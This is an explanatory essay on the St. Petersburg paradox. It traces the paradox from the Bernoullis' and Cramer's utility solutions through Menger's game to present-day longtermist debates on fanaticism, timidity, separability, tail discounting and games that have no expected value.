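# The St. Petersburg paradox in longtermist debates on fanaticism and expected value

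## The coin-flip game and the Bernoullis' answers

The St. Petersburg paradox is a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. It concerns a game of chance whose average payoff is infinite by the standard calculation, though hardly anyone would pay more than a small sum to play. Swiss and French mathematicians argued about the game in the early eighteenth century, and their debate produced the idea of utility that now underlies much of economics. Philosophers have since brought the game into debates over longtermism, the view that in many important decisions the best option is the one expected to improve the far future most. Some arguments for longtermism give great weight to a tiny chance of an enormous good, and the St. Petersburg game is the clearest case in which this reasoning seems to go wrong.

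### The game and its arithmetic

Someone flips a fair coin until it first lands heads. The player receives 2 units (of money, for now) if heads comes on the first flip, 4 if it comes on the second, 8 if it comes on the third, and in general 2^n if it first comes on flip n, which has probability 1/2^n. Every prize is finite, and the probability that the coin lands tails forever is zero.

Decision theorists use the word prospect for an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. The expected value of a prospect is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability, so a ticket with an even chance of 10 units or nothing has an expected value of 5. For the coin game the sum is

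(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

Each prize is double the last and half as likely, so every possible length of game adds exactly 1 unit to the expected value. There is no limit to how long a game can last.

Capped versions of the game, which have finite expected values, lead to the same result. If the house pays nothing when heads has not appeared by flip n, the game has an expected value of n units, or 10 units for a ten-flip cap and 1,000 for a thousand-flip cap. However the coin falls, the uncapped game pays at least as much as any capped one, and sometimes it pays more. So anyone who prices the capped games at their expected value has to price the uncapped game above every finite sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* quotes a passage in which the philosophers Alan Hájek and Harris Nover defend paying any finite price on these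 grounds.

Yet the game pays 4 units or less three times in four. A player who pays 100 units for a ticket loses money unless the first six flips land tails, which happens once in 64 games. The problem, though not a formal contradiction, is that a rule that works well for ordinary bets would have a rational person pay a fortune for a ticket that will almost certainly return very little.

### Small chances or large prizes

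Nicolaus Bernoulli of Basel posed the problem on 9 September 1713, in a letter to Pierre Rémond de Montmort, who printed it in his book on games of chance. In the version that survives in Bernoulli and Montmort's *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013), a player throws a die until a six appears and collects more coins the longer that takes. The prizes are 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on in one problem, and follow 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or one of several other progressions in the next. When the prize doubles, the expected value grows even faster with the die than with a coin. The chance of still being in play falls by only a sixth at each throw, so each further throw adds five-thirds as much to the expected value as the throw before.

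Montmort replied that the problem had no difficulty, but he did not calculate the answer. Nicolaus did so in February 1714, using x for the value of the doubling game. If the first throw is a six, the player wins 1. Otherwise, the player is back at the start of the same game with every prize doubled, a position worth 2x. Hence x = (1 + 10x)/6, which gives x = −1/4, a negative value for a game in which the player cannot lose. Nicolaus took this as a sign that the expectation was infinite or "more than infinity", and he concluded that the just value of a gamble is not always its expected value. He wrote that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls".

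Nicolaus's proposal resembled an earlier idea of his uncle Jacob, who had called an event morally certain when its probability is so close to certainty that nobody can perceive the difference, and morally impossible when its probability is no more than that difference. Jacob did not fix the threshold. *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* (2010) includes a passage in which he asks whether 99/100 is enough for a judge or whether 999/1000 is needed. Montmort could believe neither that the game was worth an infinite sum nor that the rule of expected value was false. He promised to write something, and at the end of 1716 asked for more time because he was "absent-minded and lazy".

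Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, wrote to Nicolaus on 21 May 1728 with a different solution and a simpler game that used a coin instead of a die. He observed that no sensible person would pay even 20 coins to play. He thought this was because mathematicians value money by its quantity, while people of good sense value it "in proportion to the usage that they may make of it". The infinite expectation comes from the enormous sums due after a hundred or a thousand tails, but such sums would please Cramer no more than 10 or 20 million coins. He therefore counted any amount above 2^24 coins (16,777,216) as worth no more than 2^24. In a postscript he tried a milder assumption, that the pleasure of money grows as its square root, so that 40 million coins please twice as much as 10 million.

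Nicolaus thought this missed the real reason people refuse to pay 20 coins. They have no opinion about how much better a hundred million is than ten million, he argued, and refuse because they are almost sure to lose. He admitted that he could not say how small a chance must be before it counts as nothing, since there is hardly more reason to treat a chance of 1/100 as zero than a chance of 1/99. He worked backwards from the person who will not pay 20 coins to a threshold of about 1/32, which makes the game worth 2 coins, or 2½ if a chance of exactly 1/32 still counts. That threshold fails as a general rule, because nobody would ignore a 1/32 chance of being killed.

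In the Bernoulli and Montmort collection, Cramer answered that with his own method he could at least ask himself how much wealth would be enough for him, whereas he could never fix the point at which a probability becomes zero. The choice between giving large prizes less value and ignoring small chances has remained part of the debate ever since, and the second approach, which was Nicolaus's, has modern defenders.

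### Daniel Bernoulli's utility

The paradox takes its name from the journal of the Imperial Academy of Sciences in St. Petersburg, where Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published his treatment of the game in 1738. It appeared in English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). Daniel begins with a pauper who has a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. Its expected value is 10,000 ducats, but Daniel thinks the pauper would do well to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. The ticket and the odds are the same for both men, so its worth to each must depend on something else. Daniel proposes that this is utility, the good that the money does its owner. In modern usage, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, and an agent maximizes the expected value of those numbers. They need not rise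 in proportion to money, or to any other measure of how good an outcome is.

Daniel supposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already has. A ducat then adds twice as much utility for someone who owns 100 ducats as for someone who owns 200. Utility is therefore logarithmic in wealth, rising by the same amount every time wealth doubles. By this rule he valued the game at 2 ducats for a player who owns nothing, about 3 for one who owns ten, 4 for one who owns a hundred and 6 for one who owns a thousand.

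These calculations ignore prior wealth. The logarithm of 2^n is n times the logarithm of 2, and the sum 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + … is 2. The expected utility of the game is therefore twice the logarithm of 2, or the logarithm of 4, so a ticket is worth the same as a sure 4 units. With Cramer's square root, the expected utility is 1/√2 + 1/2 + 1/(2√2) + …, or about 2.41, and squaring this gives a fair price of about 5.83 units. With a ceiling at 2^24 units, the first 24 flips contribute 1 unit each and all later flips contribute 1 unit in total, giving an expected value of 25 units.

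| Assumption about money | Fair price when the prizes are 2, 4, 8, … | Fair price when the prizes are 1, 2, 4, … |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic utility, no prior wealth | 4 | 2 |
| Square-root utility | 5.83 | 2.9 |
| Nothing above 2^24 counts | 25 | 13 |

The right-hand column gives the historical figures, which are lower because Cramer's and Daniel Bernoulli's versions of the game paid 1 coin for heads on the first flip, 2 on the second and 4 on the third, half of what the game pays here. Halving the prizes exactly halves the first two prices. The ceiling price falls from 25 to 13 instead of 12½ because the smaller prizes take one more flip to reach 2^24.

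Nicolaus read Daniel's theory in draft and called it "most ingenious", but in a letter of 1732 he denied that it solved the problem. He wanted to know what one player justly owes another for the advantage of playing, and he did not see how either player's enjoyment of money could settle that. According to Daniel, Nicolaus accepted the theory for someone assessing his own prospects but doubted it for a third person who, somewhat like a judge, assesses the prospects of others.

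### Menger's stronger game

A logarithm makes the expected value of the St. Petersburg game finite by slowing the growth in the prizes' value, but the value becomes infinite again if the prizes themselves grow fast enough. The Viennese mathematician Karl Menger made this objection in an essay published in 1934. According to his note to the later English text, *The role of uncertainty in economics* (1979), he had essentially finished the essay by 1923.

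Suppose the game pays e^(2^n) units when heads first comes up on flip n, where e is about 2.718. The first four prizes are roughly 7, 55, 2,981 and 8.9 million units. The logarithm of e^(2^n) is 2^n, so the utilities of the prizes are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the expected utility is again 1 + 1 + 1 + …. Menger's own prizes differed slightly because he adjusted them to the player's wealth so that the gain in utility was exactly 2^n. With square-root utility, prizes of 4^n have the same effect. The economist Kenneth Arrow generalized the method in a passage that Peters (2011) quotes: if utility rises without limit as money increases, then for every n there is a sum of money with a utility of 2^n, and the game can pay that sum when heads first comes up on flip n.

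A utility function is bounded if it has a ceiling that no outcome can exceed, and unbounded if it has none. Menger's construction works against every unbounded utility function but no bounded one, because an average of numbers that are all below 100 cannot be above 100. Cramer's first proposal was a crude bounded function, in which utility stops rising at a certain point. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a chocolate ice cream lover who enjoys every spoonful equally up to a pint and cannot enjoy any more after that.

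A bounded function can also keep rising forever. Suppose x units have a utility of 1 − 1/x, which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The ordinary game is then worth a sure 3 units, and Menger's game is worth about 13.8. The drawback is that someone with this utility function would take a sure 14 units over Menger's game, even though the game pays 55 or more half the time. Other bounded functions imply less risk aversion for sums of this size, but they all eventually flatten out.

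Peters, who prefers to average a gambler's growth over time, criticizes Menger's result. He points out that the smallest prize in Menger's game is more than six times the player's wealth. A player who stakes everything on a ticket therefore cannot end up poorer, so it is not obvious, as Menger thought it was, that the player would refuse. Peters adds that Menger left the ticket price out of his calculation. With logarithmic utility, and with the ticket price counted separately as Daniel Bernoulli did, the loss of utility from paying grows without limit as the price approaches the player's entire wealth.

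Both points concern buying tickets, but one can state Menger's result without them. Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, compares playing the game with receiving a sure payoff of any size. Every sure payoff has a finite logarithm, so a person with logarithmic utility must prefer the game to a trillion units for certain, or a trillion trillion, even though half the time it pays about 7. Varma's version seems to me free of Peters's objections. It also carries over to ethics, where the task is usually to rank prospects rather than buy them.

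### When the prizes are lives

The old objection that nobody could pay every possible prize has some force when the prizes are money. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey called anyone who offers the game a liar, for pretending to have an indefinitely large bank. If the bank holds 2^30 units, a little over a billion, and pays out all it has when the player wins more than that, the game's expected value is only 31 units. But the prizes need not be money. Modern statements of the paradox put them directly in units of utility, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests days in Heaven as an example, remarking that it is not clear why those should bring diminishing returns.

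The prize could instead be 2^n additional people, each with a good life. Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli both relied on the fact that a person who already has a great deal of money gains little from more. But each additional life belongs to a different person, and the ten-billionth life, if it goes as well as the first, is worth as much to the person living it. If each additional good life also adds the same amount of value to the world, as many moral philosophers hold, then there is no diminishing return to appeal to. Nicolaus's objection of 1732 is stronger here than it was against Daniel, because a person choosing on behalf of others is in something like the position of his judge, with no fortune of their own whose size could determine what the gamble is worth.

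One can still keep the game's expected utility finite by denying that each further life adds as much value as the last, or by granting that it does but using a bounded utility function anyway when outcomes are uncertain. Daniel Bernoulli could defend his utility curve by pointing to what 9,000 ducats would mean to a pauper and to a rich man, but someone who defends a ceiling on the worth of lives needs a different argument.

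## Fanaticism and the price of avoiding it

Anyone who ranks prospects by expected value and puts no upper limit on the value of lives must accept not only a high price for the St. Petersburg game but also what philosophers call fanaticism. This is the thesis that for any sure good and any positive probability, however small, there is a finite good so large that having that probability of getting it is better than the sure good. A tiny chance of one very large prize is enough to illustrate the thesis, without the coin tosses or infinite expected value of the St. Petersburg game.

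Acting on a small chance can be reasonable without being fanatical. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, describes a woman with a minor cough who skips her mother's birthday party because the cough might be COVID-19 and her grandfather will be there. Her sacrifice is reasonable even though it will probably achieve nothing. Fanaticism is the stronger claim that no chance is too small to justify a sacrifice if enough is at stake.

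Fanaticism matters to longtermists because the future could be so large. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, could hold 10^23 people. An existential catastrophe, in Bostrom's sense, would end intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Russell reports that, on Bostrom's most conservative estimate, lowering the risk of such a catastrophe by 10^-24 would be better than saving 100,000 lives directly. This assumes a future of at least 10^29 lives, which a population of 10^23 would reach in a million generations. But anyone who chose to lower the risk would almost certainly forgo saving 100,000 lives without preventing a catastrophe. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend strong longtermism, treat fanaticism as a serious objection to it.

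### The devil's trades

Rejecting fanaticism also has drawbacks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) call fanaticism "recklessness". They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, and then keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

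| Trades made | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 693 | 10^693 | about 1/2 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks excellent because it offers ten times as much life for an extra risk of at most one in a thousand. Yet a person who accepts all 50,000 trades has exchanged a sure year of life for almost no chance of surviving the night.

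Timidity is the thesis that sometimes no increase in the size of a payoff can make up for a slight fall in its probability. If timidity is false, one can start from any sure payoff, lower the probability slightly, raise the payoff enough to make the new prospect better, and repeat. A finite number of steps brings the probability down to any positive level. The probability cannot get stuck above some level, because once it is close to that level, one slight reduction reaches it and another goes below. If betterness is also transitive (if A is better than B and B than C, then A is better than C), the last prospect is better than the original sure payoff, which is what fanaticism means. So every theory of how to rank prospects must be fanatical, timid or non-transitive.

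Most contributors keep transitivity. Without it, one could hold that every trade is an improvement and that the last ticket is worse than the first, but then the dying person could not use the ranking to decide which ticket to keep. If transitivity is kept, the main alternative to fanaticism is timidity. Timidity looks worse when the payoffs are years of suffering, because a timid person would sometimes accept any increase in the length of a torment to make it slightly less likely.

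### A ceiling on value

Bounded utility leads to timidity. Under expected utility theory, a probability p of getting a larger good is better than a smaller good for sure whenever the larger good has more than 1/p times the utility. A good that large always exists if utility has no upper bound, but may not exist otherwise. Risk-weighted utility theory, which can give extra weight to bad outcomes, is also fanatical unless utility has an upper bound.

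A ceiling also affects choices at ordinary odds. Suppose 10^10 happy years bring a person extremely close to it. One coin toss gives 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the bounded view can favor the first toss, because the extra years add so little value near the ceiling that the extra second of misery outweighs them.

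*In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) rejects fanaticism but holds that a ceiling on utility is the wrong way to avoid it. In Barrett's example, a person is almost certain that the world contains 10^10 lives, but there is a 1-in-10^18 chance that it contains nobody else. One option adds 10^60 lives if the 10^10 exist, and the other adds a single life if the person is alone. If 10^10 lives are close enough to the ceiling, bounded utility favours the second option, despite its 1-in-10^18 chance of adding just one life. A defender of bounded utility can reply that the ceiling is much higher, but the same problem then arises in a world with more lives.

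### Ignoring small chances

The other timid strategy, which Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714, leaves the value of lives unchanged and treats very small probabilities as zero. Taken literally, it fails when every outcome is unlikely. In a raffle with a million tickets, each of which wins a slightly different prize, someone who ignores every outcome with a probability below 1 in 100,000 has nothing left to evaluate. The rule also depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. Ten happy years might have an even chance of happening, but each exact way those years could go is very unlikely.

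Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by looking at how extreme an outcome is instead of how improbable it is. Their version, tail discounting, sets a probability threshold. A payoff is in the right tail if the chance of doing at least that well is below the threshold, and in the left tail if the chance of doing that badly or worse is below it. The rule compares prospects by their expected value on the assumption that the payoff falls in neither tail, and uses the tails only to break ties. In the raffle, this sets aside a few of the best and worst prizes and keeps the rest. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, which Barrett traces to the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon, the simplest form of the rule values the St. Petersburg game at about 14 units.

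The difficulty now arises at the threshold. A gamble on 10^80 lives with a probability just below it is no better than a gamble on one life with a probability just above it, however close the two probabilities are. The rule also still allows long shots. If the threshold is 0.00001 and value has no ceiling, then for any sure good, a 0.000011 chance of some larger finite good is better. Few people who object to gambles just below the threshold will be happy with this one.

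Barrett answers that the threshold is vague, like the threshold for baldness. Removing one hair never seems to make a man bald, yet removing enough hairs does. In the same way, no single trade with the devil seems to make the probability negligible, although 50,000 trades together do. This explains well why each trade is tempting, but it helps less with long shots, because a vague threshold still leaves some very small probabilities above it.

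Tail discounting has another weakness, which matters more for longtermism. Suppose a charity would save 1,000 lives for certain, while a research project has a 1-in-10^18 chance of creating 10^27 lives. Tail discounting favors the charity. But if there is already a 1% chance that those 10^27 lives will exist whatever anyone does, the research raises that chance to very slightly more than 1%. Because the total is well above any plausible threshold, the tiny increase counts in full and tail discounting favors the research. Efforts to prevent extinction are like this, since humanity may well have a long future without them. Tail discounting therefore does little to block Bostrom's argument.

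### The distant galaxy

It is odd for the choice between a charity and a research project to depend on lives that will exist whichever we choose. Beckstead and Thomas show that every timid theory has this implication if the good in question can also exist far away. We can compare two plans for creating happy lives here, given uncertainty about a galaxy that nobody here can affect. Let p be much larger than q, and N much larger than n.

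| | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big plan | N lives | 0 | 0 |
| Small plan | 0 | n lives | 0 |
| Distant galaxy | n lives | 0 | 0 |
| Big plan plus galaxy | N + n lives | 0 | 0 |
| Small plan plus galaxy | n lives | n lives | 0 |

Taken alone, the big plan is clearly better, because it offers a much higher chance of many more lives. With the galaxy included, the small plan gives n lives with probability p + q, and the big plan gives N + n lives with the slightly lower probability p. Timidity implies that in some cases like this the big plan is no better, however large N is. This can be true even when the big plan, taken alone, offers a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability.

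This violates separability, the principle that the ranking of two options does not depend on what happens in places and times that neither affects. More formally, adding the same third prospect to both options never changes which is better. If separability holds, the big plan is still better once the galaxy is included, so timidity is false and, by transitivity, fanaticism is true. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, counts sensitivity to far-off events among the objectionable implications of denying fanaticism and concludes, "Better to accept fanaticism than these implications."

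### Russell's three lotteries

The argument looks weaker once one applies separability to lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. Russell adapts a 2009 proof by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, and assumes for simplicity that only the number of happy lives matters. Lottery W is the St. Petersburg game with lives as prizes. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities, but every prize is one life smaller (1, 3, 7 and so on instead of 2, 4, 8).

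W is better than X by stochastic dominance, the principle that one prospect is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. W is better than Y for the same reason.

The prizes of X and Y depend on the flips that determine W and on one bonus coin. If the bonus coin lands heads, X gives 1 life and Y gives twice the prize of W, minus 1. If it lands tails, the prizes are swapped. Each still gives 1 life half the time, 3 lives a quarter of the time and 7 an eighth of the time, as it should. In the table, "Heads, 2" means that the bonus coin lands heads and the first heads in the main sequence comes on flip 2.

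| | Heads, 1 | Heads, 2 | Heads, 3 | … | Tails, 1 | Tails, 2 | Tails, 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | … | 2 | 4 | 8 | … |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | … | 3 | 7 | 15 | … |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | … | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| X + Y | 4 | 8 | 16 | … | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| W + W | 4 | 8 | 16 | … | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |

If one copy of W is here and another is in the distant galaxy, with the same flips deciding both, separability implies that W + W is better than X + W, because W is better than X. It also implies that X + W is better than X + Y, because W is better than Y. So W + W is better than X + Y. But the last two rows are identical, so W + W and X + Y give the same number of lives in every state. If only the number of happy lives matters, separability and stochastic dominance cannot both be true.

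Stochastic dominance is hard to give up here. A version of X could use the same flips as W and always give one life fewer, so W would be certain to turn out better than that version. Anyone who denies that W is better than the original X would have to say that it matters morally which coins determine how many people live. Russell keeps the principle and takes the result as counting against separability.

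The number of lives may not be all that matters. Perhaps a galaxy can become so full of value that no addition to it could make up for a large loss elsewhere. Russell gives a model in which total utility is the sum of two bounded utilities, one for near regions and one for far regions. Separability and stochastic dominance both hold in this model, but fanaticism is false, so the model does not support the distant-galaxy argument.

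Beckstead and Thomas could reply that they allowed for modest failures of separability and objected only to the dramatic ones that timidity brings. But this reply weakens their case, because if what happens in a distant galaxy can sometimes affect which option is better here, the intuition that it never could is less reliable evidence in any particular case. Russell says he does not know whether fanaticism is true.

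### Weaker forms of separability

The contradiction needs infinitely many outcomes, so a natural repair is to limit separability to prospects with finitely many. This version is consistent with stochastic dominance and still supports the distant-galaxy argument, which uses only a few outcomes. But the limit is hard to justify, because separability rests on the idea that unaffected events are irrelevant, which applies equally to infinite lotteries. Wilkinson adds in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that, under the limited principle, a choice today could depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played the St. Petersburg game.

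His title refers to an old objection to the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average welfare. On that view, whether it is good to have a child can depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Wilkinson's own repair, published in 2024, limits separability to cases in which the background is probabilistically independent of the options, so that learning about one reveals nothing about the other. This blocks Russell's contradiction, because X, Y and W depend on the same flips. It also blocks the original distant-galaxy argument, in which the galaxy's lives exist exactly when the big plan succeeds, so Wilkinson needs a new argument for fanaticism.

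Suppose one option gives one unit of value for sure, and another gives a 1-in-1,000 chance of 2,000 units. Suppose also that the value of what happened in ancient Egypt is very uncertain, and follows a two-sided exponential distribution centered on zero with a scale of 2,000 units. Without either option, the total has a 50% chance of reaching zero or more. The sure unit raises that chance by about 0.025 percentage points, and the gamble raises it by about 0.032. The sure unit makes a difference only if the value from Egypt is below zero by no more than one unit, whereas a winning gamble makes up any shortfall of up to 2,000. The gamble also gives a higher chance of reaching any other level, so the gamble plus Egypt stochastically dominates the sure unit plus Egypt. Egypt is independent of both options, so the gamble must also be better when Egypt is left out. With a large enough prize and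 enough uncertainty about the background value, the argument works for any probability, however small.

Wilkinson stops at independent backgrounds because, in that case, whatever happened in Egypt adds the same constant to both options. This changes nothing relevant to the comparison, so it should not change the verdict. With a correlated background, each discovery about Egypt also changes the odds of the options themselves.

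But the principle implies more than fanaticism. Wilkinson acknowledges that similar reasoning applies to any two options with different expected values, and that it almost always favors the one with the higher expected value. Someone who would rather save 10 lives for certain than take an even chance of saving 21 or none must therefore reject the principle, even though that preference is not extreme.

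Barrett also objects that independence is the wrong criterion. Facts about physics or human nature might have affected the Egyptians' welfare and might also affect the results of what people do now. The Egyptians' welfare would then be correlated with the results of today's options, even though no one can influence it. If the restricted principle was meant to keep unaffected events out of the decision, it fails to do so.

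Barrett prefers to apply tail discounting to the difference an option makes, compared with what would have happened anyway. The charity is then better than the research project whatever the chance that 10^27 lives will exist regardless, and distant galaxies no longer affect the comparison. But this view violates stochastic dominance. Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that a 1-in-5 chance counts as negligible, and that five equally likely states already contain 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 lives. Adding one life in every state gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Adding 1,000 lives in the first state only gives 1,000, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The second set of totals is the same as the first except that it has 1,000 in place of 5, so the second option stochastically dominates the first. Yet the first option ranks higher on this view, because the 1-in-5 chance of making a big difference is ignored.

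People who hold this view can also be led through a series of trades that loses them money. Suppose a person ignores any change in probability of 5 percentage points or less and starts with a sure million dollars. That person will pay a little to exchange it for a 95% chance of a million plus a sure $50, and a little more to exchange that for a 90% chance plus a sure $100. Trading back to the sure million would now raise the probability by 10 percentage points, which is too much to ignore, so the person pays again and ends up back at the start with less money. Barrett replies that fanatics are open to worse exploitation, because they must value some gambles more than any outcome those gambles could produce. If so, consistency gives no reason to prefer fanaticism. Barrett ultimately decides against fanaticism because it seems so implausible, but that will not persuade people who distrust their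 intuitions about enormous numbers.

### Tarsney's middle position

In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) finds a different argument for fanaticism the most compelling. It starts from the principle that if two prospects give every possible person the same chances of the same kinds of life, neither prospect is better than the other.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely states, and in each of them a different group of happy people would exist, large enough to make the world better than some sure good. This prospect is better than the sure good however things turn out. Now suppose instead that all 1,000 groups would exist in one state and none in the other 999. Each person still has a 1-in-1,000 chance of existing with the same kind of life, so the new prospect is as good as the old one. A 1-in-1,000 chance of an enormous population is therefore better than the sure good,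 and with more states the chance can be as small as one likes.

This argument has the same problem as the one about the galaxy. If lotteries can have infinitely many outcomes, two lotteries can give every possible person the same chances even though every outcome of one is better than every outcome of the other. Fanatics can limit the principle about personal chances to finite cases, but Tarsney prefers to drop it. He doubts there is any deep fact about which person in one possible world is the same as a person in another, and without such facts the principle has little support.

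Tarsney also rejects the most thorough opposition to fanaticism. Someone who holds this view always prefers one more certain happy year to a one-in-a-million change in the chance of anything else. Suppose they face a million equally likely states, each with a million happy years. Each step adds a year to every state and takes a million years from one of them, a different state each time. The person counts every step as an improvement, but after a million steps each state has gained and lost a million years, so the prospect is the same as at the start.

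Tarsney concludes that rationality permits a range of attitudes between these extremes. A person may use any bounded utility function that ranks better outcomes higher, whether its ceiling is low enough to rule out most long shots or high enough to allow nearly all of them. In practice the range is narrower, because real choices are made under great uncertainty about the rest of the world, which can have the same effect as the uncertainty about Egypt in Wilkinson's example. Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance must then very often choose as an expected-value maximizer would, even when the probabilities seem small, and may refuse a long shot only when the odds are extreme enough.

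## Gambles with no fair price and futures with no expected value

### Infinite sums and sums with no answer

The St. Petersburg game has an infinite expected value. Every term in the sum is positive, so the total passes any finite number whatever the order of the terms. In the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004, the total depends on the order. The player again flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on flip n, the player wins 2^n/n units when n is odd and pays that amount when n is even.

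| First heads on flip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | … |
| Payoff | 2 | −2 | 8/3 | −4 | 32/5 | … |
| Contribution to expected value | 1 | −1/2 | 1/3 | −1/4 | 1/5 | … |

In this order the contributions add up to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. If two negative terms follow each positive one (1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …), they add up to half as much. The positive terms alone sum to infinity and the negative terms alone to minus infinity, so changing how quickly terms are taken from each group can produce any total.

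The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Nover and Hájek's argument that the game's value cannot depend on the order in which its payoffs are listed, even if that is the order of the flips. Suppose the house writes each possible payoff on a card, drops the cards and picks them up in a different order. The game is still the same. Its expected value is therefore undefined, not infinite.

Infinite expected values also do little to help rank options. The philosopher Mark Colyvan devised the Petrograd game, which always pays one unit more than the St. Petersburg game. It is obviously better, yet both games have the same infinite expected value. Colyvan proposes comparing the games flip by flip and taking the expected difference, which is 1 unit in Petrograd's favor. This method still favors Petrograd if it pays one unit less than St. Petersburg when heads first comes up on flip 100. Neither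 game then always pays more, but the expected difference is only slightly below 1.

The remedy fails when the options differ in how likely they are to lead to a St. Petersburg game. Suppose one game gives a free St. Petersburg ticket if heads first comes on flip 2, and an otherwise identical game gives it if heads first comes on flip 3. The ticket is twice as likely in the first game, so the first game is better. But the difference in expected value between the games is plus infinity if heads first comes on flip 2 and minus infinity if it first comes on flip 3, and these have no sum.

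Any option that might lead to such a game also lacks an expected value. Hájek and Michael Smithson imagine someone choosing between pizza and Chinese food who gives some minuscule probability to ending up in a Pasadena game. Even if every term of the series is multiplied by one in a trillion, the total still depends on the order in which the terms are added, so dinner has no expected value either.

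### A gamble better than anything it can pay

Beckstead and Thomas show that fanaticism leads to a similar problem even without expected value theory. For any payoff x0, fanaticism implies that there is a payoff x1 so good that a 1/2 chance of it is better than x0 for sure. There is also an x2 such that a 1/4 chance of it is better than x1 for sure, an x3 such that a 1/8 chance of it is better than x2 for sure, and so on. For someone who maximizes expected value, the sequence could be 1, 3, 13, 105, 1,681, but a fanatic with a different attitude to risk will have some such sequence too.

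A generalized St. Petersburg gamble flips a coin until it lands heads, and yields x1 if that happens on flip 1, x2 if it happens on flip 2, and so on. This gamble is at least as good as a 1/8 chance of x3 and nothing otherwise, because it never yields less. A 1/8 chance of x3 is better than x2 for sure, so the gamble is better than x2. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the gamble is better than every payoff it could produce.

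Two principles now conflict. Outcome-outcome dominance, which the construction used, holds that if A turns out at least as well as B no matter what happens, then A is at least as good as B. Prospect-outcome dominance holds that if A is better than every possible outcome of B, then A is better than B. This second principle implies that the gamble is better than itself, because the gamble is better than each of its possible outcomes. A fanatic who keeps transitivity has to give up one of the two principles. The main timid theories can keep both because, for example, a ceiling on utility eventually ends the sequence of payoffs.

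Beckstead and Thomas find outcome-outcome dominance the more compelling of the two, and it is hard to see how a fanatic could give it up. The remaining option is to give up prospect-outcome dominance, which affects ordinary-looking choices as well as strange gambles.

### Lin's ticket

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) describes Lin, who values each extra dollar as much as the last. She follows expected value for gambles with finitely many outcomes and always respects dominance, so she values a St. Petersburg ticket above every finite sum. But she would lose by exchanging something worth more than any finite sum, such as a priceless artwork or true love, for a ticket that is certain to pay a finite amount. A fair price would have to exceed every finite sum, but any such price is too high, so the ticket has no fair price. Using exotic infinite numbers as utilities does not help,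 because a sure thing with any such utility would still be either better or worse than the ticket.

Lin gets her ticket cheaply. She then sees an advertisement from someone in Long Beach offering a St. Petersburg ticket for a different coin, plus $100, in exchange for another St. Petersburg ticket. The round trip costs $50, so Lin goes, expecting to come out $50 ahead. On the doorstep she reads that the other coin first landed heads on the fourth flip. That ticket is worth $16, so the swap would bring her $116. Her own ticket, still unplayed, is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home, having lost the $50 she spent on the trip.

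Lin would have refused the swap whatever the other ticket had turned out to pay. Foreseeing this would have kept her at home, but planning ahead does not solve her problem. Suppose instead that the other owner is coming to her, will first reveal what Lin's own ticket pays, and will then offer to swap tickets if Lin pays $100. Lin knows that she will accept, since her ticket will by then be worth some finite sum. At present she thinks that swap is a bad deal, so she will pay $50 to avoid the meeting, although she could have attended it, refused the swap, and kept both her ticket and her money.

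Under the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle of rational choice, if one option is at least as good as another given each possible answer to a question, it is at least as good overall, and it is better overall if it is also better given some answer. This principle covers questions with finitely many answers. What Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle extends it to questions with an infinite list of answers. Lin violates the extended principle. She prefers her own ticket given any result of the other coin, and the other ticket given any result of her own coin, so the principle would require her to prefer each ticket to the other.

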